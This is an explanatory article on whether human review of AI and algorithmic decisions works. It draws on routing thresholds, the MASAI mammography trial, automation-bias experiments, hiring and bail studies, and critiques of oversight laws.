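AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an older study of breast screening. Researchers took the cancers that screening had found and calculated how many radiologists would have missed if they had not read the mammograms with the lowest AI scores. They would have missed none by leaving 60% of the mammograms unread, 0.3% by leaving 70% unread, and 2.6% by leaving 80% unread. Going from 70% to 80% saves as much reading as going from 60% to 70%, but adds about eight times as many missed cancers. Whoever sets τ decides whether the saved reading justifies the extra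 missed cancers. The calculation covers only cancers that screening had found, so it leaves out any that both the radiologists and the software would have missed.

The confidence score usually comes from the probability that the software assigns to its own answer. If the score is calibrated, answers with a probability of 0.99, for example, are right 99% of the time. A threshold of 0.99 on an uncalibrated score may still separate easier cases from harder ones, but the operator can't conclude that only 1% of the unreviewed answers are wrong.

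### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold does not depend on how likely the human is to be right. Researchers have therefore developed "learning to defer" methods, which, as Jones and colleagues put it, learn to abstain on cases that human experts are more likely to get right. In the simplest version, the software estimates its own chance of being right about a case and the human's, and hands the case over only if the human's is higher.

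The two methods can route the same cases in opposite ways. Suppose the software has a 70% chance of reading a blurred X-ray correctly and the radiologist has a 60% chance. On a sharp image of a rare condition, the software has a 90% chance and the radiologist 99%. A threshold of 80% would send the blurred image to the radiologist and leave the sharp one to the software, so the expected number of correct readings would be 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 out of two. Learning to defer would do the reverse, which raises the expected number to 0.7 + 0.99 = 1.69.

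To estimate where people err, the software needs records of their decisions on cases where somebody later established the right answer. An operator that stops reviewing a category of cases also stops collecting these records for it. The estimates can also go out of date, since a radiologist whose workload has doubled will probably make more mistakes than the records suggest.

### Confident errors about one group

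Selective classification can improve accuracy on average while widening the gap between groups of people. Jones and colleagues tested it on five datasets of photographs, text and X-rays. In one, the software had to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so software can learn to take the tube as a sign of the disease. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

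Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the software abstained more often, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy did not always benefit. That group's accuracy fell on a set of celebrity photographs, and it sometimes rose and sometimes fell on three other datasets, including the X-rays. On the fifth, in which the software judged whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

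This happens when the software's confidence scores for a group are at least as high for its errors as for its correct answers. Suppose it is right about 60 of 100 patients in a group, and a confidence threshold leaves it to decide 50 of them, 25 correctly and 25 wrongly. Its accuracy is then 50% on the cases it decides, down from 60% for the whole group, and no human will see those 25 errors. Lowering the threshold would not help these patients, because it would send fewer of them to a human.

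Jones and colleagues had more success with software trained to be about equally accurate for every group before it abstained. Abstaining then improved accuracy for each group. However, for this training the developer must know which group each person in the training data belongs to, and many developers don't. Operators without that information can't check for the problem either, and average accuracy would not reveal it.

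### One threshold and eight configurations

An operator can also change who gets human review while keeping the threshold the same. In *Beyond accuracy*, a University College London study, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 Prime Minister's Questions into 21 policy topics. Members of Parliament asked the questions between 1997 and 2008, and human coders had already given each one a topic. Yorke drew 60 questions from most topics so that common topics would not dominate the sample, and counted the model as accurate when it chose the same topic as the coders.

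The study compared eight configurations of the same model. The default gave the model full descriptions of the topics and six worked examples. Others left out the examples, mentioned the historical period or the MP's party, asked the model to reason before answering, or let it reply in free text. An operator might choose any of these for cost, speed or convenience.

Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different topics under different configurations. Some of this variation was random. When Yorke ran the default configuration five times without changing it, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.8% of questions.

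Yorke then applied a hypothetical review rule, flagging every output with a score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, depending on the configuration. The table compares the default configuration with the one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its last row is calculated from the other three.

| | Default | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all outputs | 69.6% | 68.5% |
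| Flagged for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy, unflagged outputs | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Unflagged outputs that differ from the human coding | about 126 | about 372 |

Under the default, about two-thirds of the outputs that differed from the human coding would have gone to a reviewer. With step-by-step reasoning, almost none would have, because nearly every output scored close to one whether or not it matched the human coding. An operator that switched to step-by-step reasoning would see almost the same accuracy and a much smaller review queue, and might consider the change an improvement.

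Yorke's score was the highest probability that the model gave to any valid topic code at one selected point in its output, not a calibrated estimate of whether the answer was right. When the model reasoned first, that point could come before the final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, but it does show that a rule can stop working even when its wording stays the same. An operator could discover this by checking some unflagged outputs.

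No reviewers took part, so the study cannot show how many errors people would have corrected. It covers one task and one model, and Yorke could analyse only eight of the original 17 configurations because the raw outputs were lost. Some of the human labels also have reasonable alternatives. For example, when an MP asked about a refuge for women facing domestic violence, the coders filed the question under law and crime, while three configurations classified it as social welfare.

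If people reviewed only the 291 questions on which the configurations disagreed, they would miss another 191 on which all eight configurations agreed with each other but differed from the coders. The configurations share a model, so they can share its mistakes. Dropping the disputed questions from the test also raised the default's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers, so an operator could truthfully report the higher figure and still mislead readers.

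The errors were also unevenly spread. The eight configurations each labelled 60 questions about public lands, and 440 of the 480 labels differed from the human coding. Many of these put the question under international affairs. Anyone using the labels to study Parliament's priorities would have underestimated its interest in public lands. The same five topics were the most common under every configuration, but the top two swapped places under three of them.

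### Who chooses the number

Yorke also analysed 37 documents on the use of AI by public bodies, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU. Under these documents, organisations should test AI outputs and have people review them where the stakes are high, but suppliers and operators are left to make important choices about measures and thresholds.

Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system must test it against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose. The British government's AI Playbook says public bodies should identify objective measures, but it doesn't prescribe a common metric or threshold. A British testing framework gives the example of requiring reviewers to find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable, but this is a pass mark for a whole system and doesn't determine which outputs a person sees. Other UK guidance describes sending uncertain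 or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers.

Under the AI Act, a public body may count as both supplier and operator if it builds a classifier on a purchased model and puts it into service under its own name. It would then choose the threshold, test it and be responsible for the results. For many of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, suppliers also assess for themselves whether their systems comply.

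Different uses need different thresholds, since a wrong topic label on an old parliamentary question does less harm than a missed tumour. Yorke accepts this but wants organisations to justify their choices, for example in a short record of the exact configuration, the cases they excluded from testing and the review rule. Such a record would have shown the difference between the two configurations in the table. Some of the British guidance already recommends that public bodies test what triggers a handover to a human and run the same prompt several times.

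The analysis covers what the documents require, so it doesn't show what organisations do. Yorke coded the documents with AI assistance and checked every entry, but the study reports no measure of whether a second person would have coded them the same way.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) examined whether an AI score could determine which mammograms need a second radiologist. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, although most women have no cancer and radiologists are in short supply. The trial tested the AI-based approach by following up all the women, including those whose mammograms got less human review.

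*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading without AI. For the other half, ScreenPoint Medical's program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

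The software therefore never cleared a woman by itself. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas, after first reading the images without them. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could also refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists whatever its score, so the routing rule alone did not determine which cases got extra review.

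| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives among them | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The increase in detection was statistically significant, but the small increase in recalls was not. The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the software had scored in the top 1%, so they did not simply follow the score.

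The supplier's scale, the researchers' protocol and the radiologists' referrals determined who had a second reader. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but only 7.2% of those in the trial scored 10, so fewer women had a second reader than the design implied. Women could opt out and have standard double reading, and 172 did. The invitations explained the study, and the Swedish Ethical Review Authority had waived written consent.

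### Finding the cancers that screening missed

Detecting more cancers does not prove that the women whose scans received less review were safe. A single radiologist might still have missed tumours that a second would have caught, while the software's marks helped to find others. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

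In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). These rates correspond to 82 and 93 cases, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper limit, an 18% increase, is just inside that margin. The 12% fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also points out. So the trial supports the claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but it can't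 establish that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening detected, did rise significantly:

338/(338 + 82) ≈ 80.5% in the AI group, and 262/(262 + 93) ≈ 73.8% in the control group.

Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures are harder to interpret, because screening in the AI group found 76 more cancers but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other additional cancers may be tumours that the next round would have found at a later stage, in which case earlier detection could help. Some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive cancers most associated with overtreatment, which is reassuring, but only longer follow-up can show whether finding the additional cancers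 helped.

A hospital that simply adopted the routing rule could not have learned this from its own review records. It would know how many cancers the second reader caught among women with a score of 10, but most of the other women would have had no second reading, so it couldn't count the cancers a second reader would have caught among them. Follow-up fills part of this gap, because a tumour that causes symptoms a year later appears in the cancer registry however many radiologists read the mammogram.

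Even with follow-up, the hospital could not tell from 82 interval cancers alone whether omitting second readings had done any harm, because some interval cancers grow quickly after screening or do not show up on a mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites earlier studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous image. The control group provides the comparison, and because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should differ only in how radiologists read their mammograms.

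Comparing low-scoring women with high-scoring women within the AI group would not work, since the software had selected the low-scoring women because they were less likely to have cancer.

A random audit is a cheaper check, but it would need far more than the 200 cases that were enough in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions. A second reader finds only about 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women screened, according to an analysis that Lång and colleagues cite. At that rate, radiologists would need about 6,800 extra readings for a 95% chance of finding at least one extra cancer. The rate is probably lower among women with low scores, which would mean even more readings. An audit could also find only cancers that the second reader recognises, whereas follow-up can reveal those that everybody missed.

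### Other clinics, other software

The trial compared two complete procedures, so it can't separate the effect of removing a second reader from the effect of giving the remaining reader AI marks and scores. A clinic that used the score only to reduce the number of readings might not get the same results. The trial also allowed only radiologists with more than two years in breast imaging to read alone, and less experienced readers might be more easily swayed by a wrong score.

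All the women were screened in one Swedish region, on one make of machine and with one AI product. The programme starts at age 40 and recalls few women by international standards. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026) note in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow in real-world US-wide* that in the US a single radiologist normally reads each examination, women come every year, and clinics use three-dimensional imaging. US clinics usually have no second reading to remove, so the workload saving and the safety result don't carry over directly.

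MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the score works equally well across those groups. The improvement in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density, which is some evidence against the pattern that Jones and colleagues describe. Invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, deserve watching. Screening found 31 in the AI group and 40 in the control group, but the numbers are small and the difference may be due to chance.

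A more radical routing rule lets the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. In a Spanish trial of this rule with 31,301 women, two radiologists read the remaining mammograms with AI support. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, while recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The trial was paired, according to cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast*, which means that the researchers applied both the AI strategy and standard reading to the same women. They could therefore see whether standard reading found cancers in mammograms that the software had cleared, though cancers that both missed would emerge only later. A clinic that adopted this rule would give some women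 a result that no human had checked, and the GDPR's tighter limits on automated decisions based on health data might then apply.

Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported reading, according to Lund University, but they may not use the software that MASAI tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, the version used in the trial. The share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The update looks like an improvement, but it also changes which women get a second radiologist, even if a region keeps its threshold at 10. A region could check the effect by continuing to assign some women to double reading at random and comparing interval cancers between the two groups two years later.

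## What reviewers do with the cases they are shown

Human review helps only if the reviewer corrects the software's wrong answers and leaves the right ones alone. Reviewers often fail at one or the other. In some studies, they accepted nearly everything the software suggested, while in others they rejected good advice and made worse decisions.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues tested how far radiologists would follow an AI system that was sometimes wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system credible.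 Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures may not hold in a clinic, because the readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and no patient depended on their answers. But 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, so the readers had more reason to become suspicious than users of a good product would.

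Deference can also make people see disease that isn't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The groups were very small, but the same people read the same scans under both conditions, so the AI likely caused the change.

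Studies without such a comparison can overstate deference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counts an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even though some trainees might have made the same mistake alone.

### Bias that no single case reveals

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to choose job candidates for interview, with help from a simulated AI. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Two of the four qualified candidates were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. They matched the qualified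 candidates' work histories for quality and signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage groups.

Participants chose without AI first. In later rounds the AI recommended one candidate from each group, leaned towards one group, or recommended only candidates from one group. The researchers counted how often participants picked more white than non-white candidates. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

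| AI recommendations | White majority among those picked |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One from each group | 49% |
| Leaning towards white candidates | 75% |
| White candidates only | 90% |
| Non-white candidates only | 9% |

When the AI was only somewhat biased, participants favoured white candidates about as often as it did. Even those who rated the recommendations as poor often shifted towards them. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, concluded that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". She also cited a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

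The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a reviewer who followed the AI made no obvious mistake about any one vacancy. Reviewers had a minute for each CV, and following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone looks at many choices together, which a manager filling one post cannot do. An employer could detect it by comparing how often the tool recommends candidates from each group, whether or not anyone reviews the individual recommendations.

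Most participants were not professional recruiters, and about 39% reported a little experience hiring or managing people. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a detectable difference to their choices.

### Professionals who ignored good advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre obtained a very different result with professionals. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, while the "fair" ones did not.

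The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to play the employer or the lender. Each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. They earned more if an applicant they chose performed well. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

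The professionals largely ignored both systems. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned more by following either AI every time, so Gaudeul and colleagues call the problem algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to use even good advice from software.

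The AI nevertheless changed who was chosen. The professionals favoured women when they had no AI advice. That preference disappeared with the fair AI. They discriminated against women when they used the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, and it also led them to discriminate against Italians. A group of reviewers can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports the widely repeated finding that overseers were just as likely to follow advice from an unfair AI as from a fair one. The overseers failed to distinguish between the two, but they did not accept whatever the software recommended, since they followed neither AI's advice very closely.

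The two hiring experiments differ in too many ways to show why one group deferred and the other didn't. The American participants read full CVs under time pressure. The European professionals saw six facts about each applicant, had money at stake, and had written down which kinds of applicant they preferred before they saw the AI's grades. They may have been more willing to defend a view they had already committed to.

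Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They generally saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, feedback that reviewers need in order to learn when to trust the software.

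### A fault at a child welfare hotline

People may behave differently when a real child is involved. Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county investigates. Since August 2016, software has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, investigation is "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to close the call.

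For a time, a fault fed wrong data into the software, often recording a zero for families that had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Introducing such errors deliberately would have been unethical, so the fault provided a rare test of real reviewers. The analysis covered 11,802 calls and excluded those that the law required staff to investigate.

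Staff paid attention to the software. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they did not always follow it, and they followed it less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all calls shown as mandatory, and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly marked that way.

Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the calls scored too low and only 15% of the rest, so the staff's suspicions were often justified. Scores that were too high made little difference to the staff's decisions, except in the highest range.

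The recalculated score is only a prediction, so a low one doesn't prove that an investigation was unnecessary. Most of the errors were also small. Still, staff told many of the wrong scores from the right ones without knowing that the scoring had malfunctioned.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the working conditions helped. Staff heard the call and could open the underlying records, which were often correct even when the software's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. Staff who have the software's scores from the start may never learn that skill, and the study can't show whether they would do as well.

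### Bail judges who override

American bail judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and many see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation first. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved on the algorithm's advice. Judges there are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another offence, so researchers have a clear standard for evaluating their decisions.

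Even so, the comparison is difficult because the court finds out whether a defendant would turn up only if the judge releases him. Lenient judges had released people whom stricter colleagues would have detained. Because the rota assigned judges to cases more or less by chance, the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to help estimate how those people behave. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone did not make a judge look worse.

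In NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges departed from the algorithm in 18% of cases, overriding 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

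The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of facts it left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also overreacted after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, releasing fewer of the other defendants who came before them even though those defendants were no more dangerous than before.

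The two groups had similar years of experience, although the less accurate judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. The two groups also overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, which matters most for anyone monitoring reviewers.

A rule change in Kentucky made it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Judges could already see whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state also began recommending that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone raised the number of decisions without money bail by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

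The recommendation gave judges no new information about the defendant, so Albright's explanation for its effect is that a judge who follows it can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime. Albright also found that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

Many Kentucky judges kept overruling the recommendation. According to *Roadblock to Reform*, a report by the American Constitution Society, an advocacy group, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67%, whereas full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. A recommendation can change many decisions and still leave most of the intended reform undone. The release rate can also change less than the bail decisions do, because some defendants are released by paying bail.

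### Why an override rate is not enough

Operators can easily count how often reviewers change an output, and a very low figure may suggest that nobody is reading the cases. But a good reviewer and a bad one can have the same figure. If 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions are wrong, one reviewer could correct all 100 while another reverses 100 correct decisions and misses every error.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
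|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 80 | 10 |
| Right decisions made wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 40 | 180 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 10%, but Reviewer A removes more than half of the errors, while Reviewer B nearly doubles them. An operator should expect B's result from someone who overrides 100 cases at random.

More generally, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The override rate is then eh + (1 − e)f, and review reduces the number of errors only if

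eh > (1 − e)f.

To estimate h and f separately, the operator must know the right answer for at least some cases. That may require a second, independent decision or a later outcome, such as whether the defendant came to court. An operator of AI agents has the same problem if it reports only how often users approve the agents' actions.

The inequality also shows why reviewers find it hard to improve good software. If 15% of outputs are wrong and the reviewer corrects half of them, review helps as long as she wrongly changes fewer than about 8.8% of the right ones. If only 1% are wrong, that limit falls to about 0.5%, or one in 200. This calculation counts both kinds of mistake equally. In breast screening, a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall, so a clinic could reasonably accept more unnecessary recalls.

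### Rare errors, little time and early answers

People also become worse at finding errors when there are few to find. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who seldom find anything become more willing to conclude that nothing is there, rather than less able to see it.

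Laboratory tests of AI support may therefore make reviewers look more alert than they would be at work. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how radiologists respond to AI and to a high rate of cancer. Half of the mammograms they used came from women with breast cancer, whereas screening found cancer in about 0.5% of women in the MASAI trial's control group.

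This effect helps reviewers when a good routing rule concentrates errors in their queue, but it makes random audits harder. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit decisions, 15% of the cases sent to reviewers were wrong, compared with 1.7% of the rest. Someone auditing the rest will see dozens of correct decisions in a row and may well miss the next wrong one. The operator should therefore not assume that its auditors detect errors at the same rate as its ordinary reviewers.

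Lack of time probably adds to the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased reliance on software. Time pressure could help explain why the hotline staff, who could look through a family's records, caught errors, while the online recruiters, who had four minutes for five CVs, mostly followed the AI. But the two groups differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

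The order in which reviewers see information also matters. Someone who reads a score first may look for evidence that supports it and stop once they find some. The red label in the ICO's case study may have had this effect on the hiring manager.

### What might make reviewers better

One remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and similar designs on volunteers choosing healthier ingredients for meals with a simulated AI's help. Some had to commit to an answer first, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did, but did not eliminate it. The volunteers gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so an operator that lets its staff choose the design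 may end up with a less effective one.

Deciding first also takes longer, because the reviewer has to assess the claim from scratch. If staff do this for every claim, the software saves them little work. An operator could reserve the procedure for cases where a mistake would be serious, or for a random share of cases. Deciding first won't correct a reviewer's own prejudices either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had stated their preferences in advance, and those preferences still influenced whom they chose.

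Planted test cases address the problem of rare errors. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues tried several ways to stop people overlooking rare objects, and most failed. But volunteers stayed more alert to rare objects after a short burst of practice in which the objects were common and the volunteers learned after each image whether they had been right.

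A benefits agency could do something similar by adding old claims that contain known mistakes to the queue and telling staff afterwards which ones they missed. This would also give the agency a direct estimate of h. It would need to plant correct decisions too, both to estimate f and because staff might otherwise learn that changing everything suspicious earns a good mark. The planted claims would have to look ordinary, and the agency would have to keep them from taking effect. Searching for tools in pictures is much simpler than assessing a benefit claim, so the agency should measure whether the practice helps its own staff.

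Requiring written reasons has less direct support. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to account for their decisions relied less on automation. But if staff must justify only their overrides, accepting the software's answer becomes the easier choice. Allegheny County had a rule of this kind, which required a supervisor's approval to close a "mandatory" call. Staff still overrode the software by closing a third of these calls, though the rule may have discouraged some overrides. An operator could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the software.

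Public pressure is a weaker remedy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, so following the recommendations more often did not make the judges noticeably more accurate. They may have wanted to avoid being the judge who released someone against advice.

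Wilson and colleagues tried a form of bias training. Before choosing candidates, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants appeared to be about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The overall interaction between the order of tasks and the status of the job was significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

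Changing the software may be more reliable than training the person. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who used the fair AI no longer discriminated by gender, even though they often ignored it. Kentucky's experience suggests that designers can also choose whether to show a prediction alone or add a recommendation. Adding one will change more decisions, which is good only if the recommendation is usually right.

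### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that legislators have relied on human review without checking whether people can do it. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others tell staff to use their discretion or require their involvement to be "meaningful". Few of the policies cite evidence that human oversight protects anyone, and those that discuss the evidence usually express doubts.

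Green argues that requiring human review makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable without making it safe, because most research suggests that people can't reliably detect a bad output or decide when to override it. The agency can say that a person makes the final decision, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person. Robodebt fits this description fairly well, since staff were formally responsible for debt notices that they had no realistic chance to check.

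He concludes that an agency should have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, not that governments should let software decide alone. If the agency proposes human review, it must also show evidence that the review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then examine this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm until it had democratic approval.

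The evidence supports much of the first step in Green's argument. The radiologists in Dratsch's study, the American volunteers and most of the bail judges all failed in ways that a rule requiring "human review" would not prevent. But Allegheny's staff corrected many faulty scores, and a tenth of the judges outperformed the algorithm. Some reviewers therefore succeed under some conditions, and an agency cannot know whether its own will until it tests them. This weakens Green's general claim about human ability but strengthens his case for demanding local evidence.

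Green fears that responsibility will fall on junior staff, but Albright's results suggest that judges in Kentucky used the recommendation to shift some of it away from themselves. Both can happen in the same system. The agency can blame the official who signed, the official can blame the score, and a person who receives a wrong decision then finds nobody who accepts responsibility for it.

Public approval may also be inadequate. The behaviour of judges before elections suggests that public attention can encourage caution over accuracy, although voters judging a bail decision are in a different position from citizens examining a test report. A council or parliament that approves an algorithm will need people who can understand the evidence and are willing to refuse. Otherwise, its approval could become another formality that makes a weak system look respectable.

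### Saying what the human is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, criticise the same laws from another direction. Legislators tend to assume that adding a person to an automated system combines the strengths of both, when it can just as easily combine their weaknesses. They also seldom specify what they want the person to do. The three law professors identify several roles, including:

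- correcting errors, including biased ones;
- keeping the system working when it breaks down;
- giving reasons that make a decision legitimate;
- treating the people affected with dignity;
- taking responsibility for the result;
- slowing the process down.

These roles need different working conditions, so a law should specify the reviewer's role and require the conditions for it. Someone who corrects errors needs information that the software lacks and enough time to use it. Someone whose role is to treat a claimant with dignity needs to listen to her, and may be doing the job properly even if the outcome never changes. Someone whose role is to take responsibility needs the power to refuse, or they become a scapegoat.

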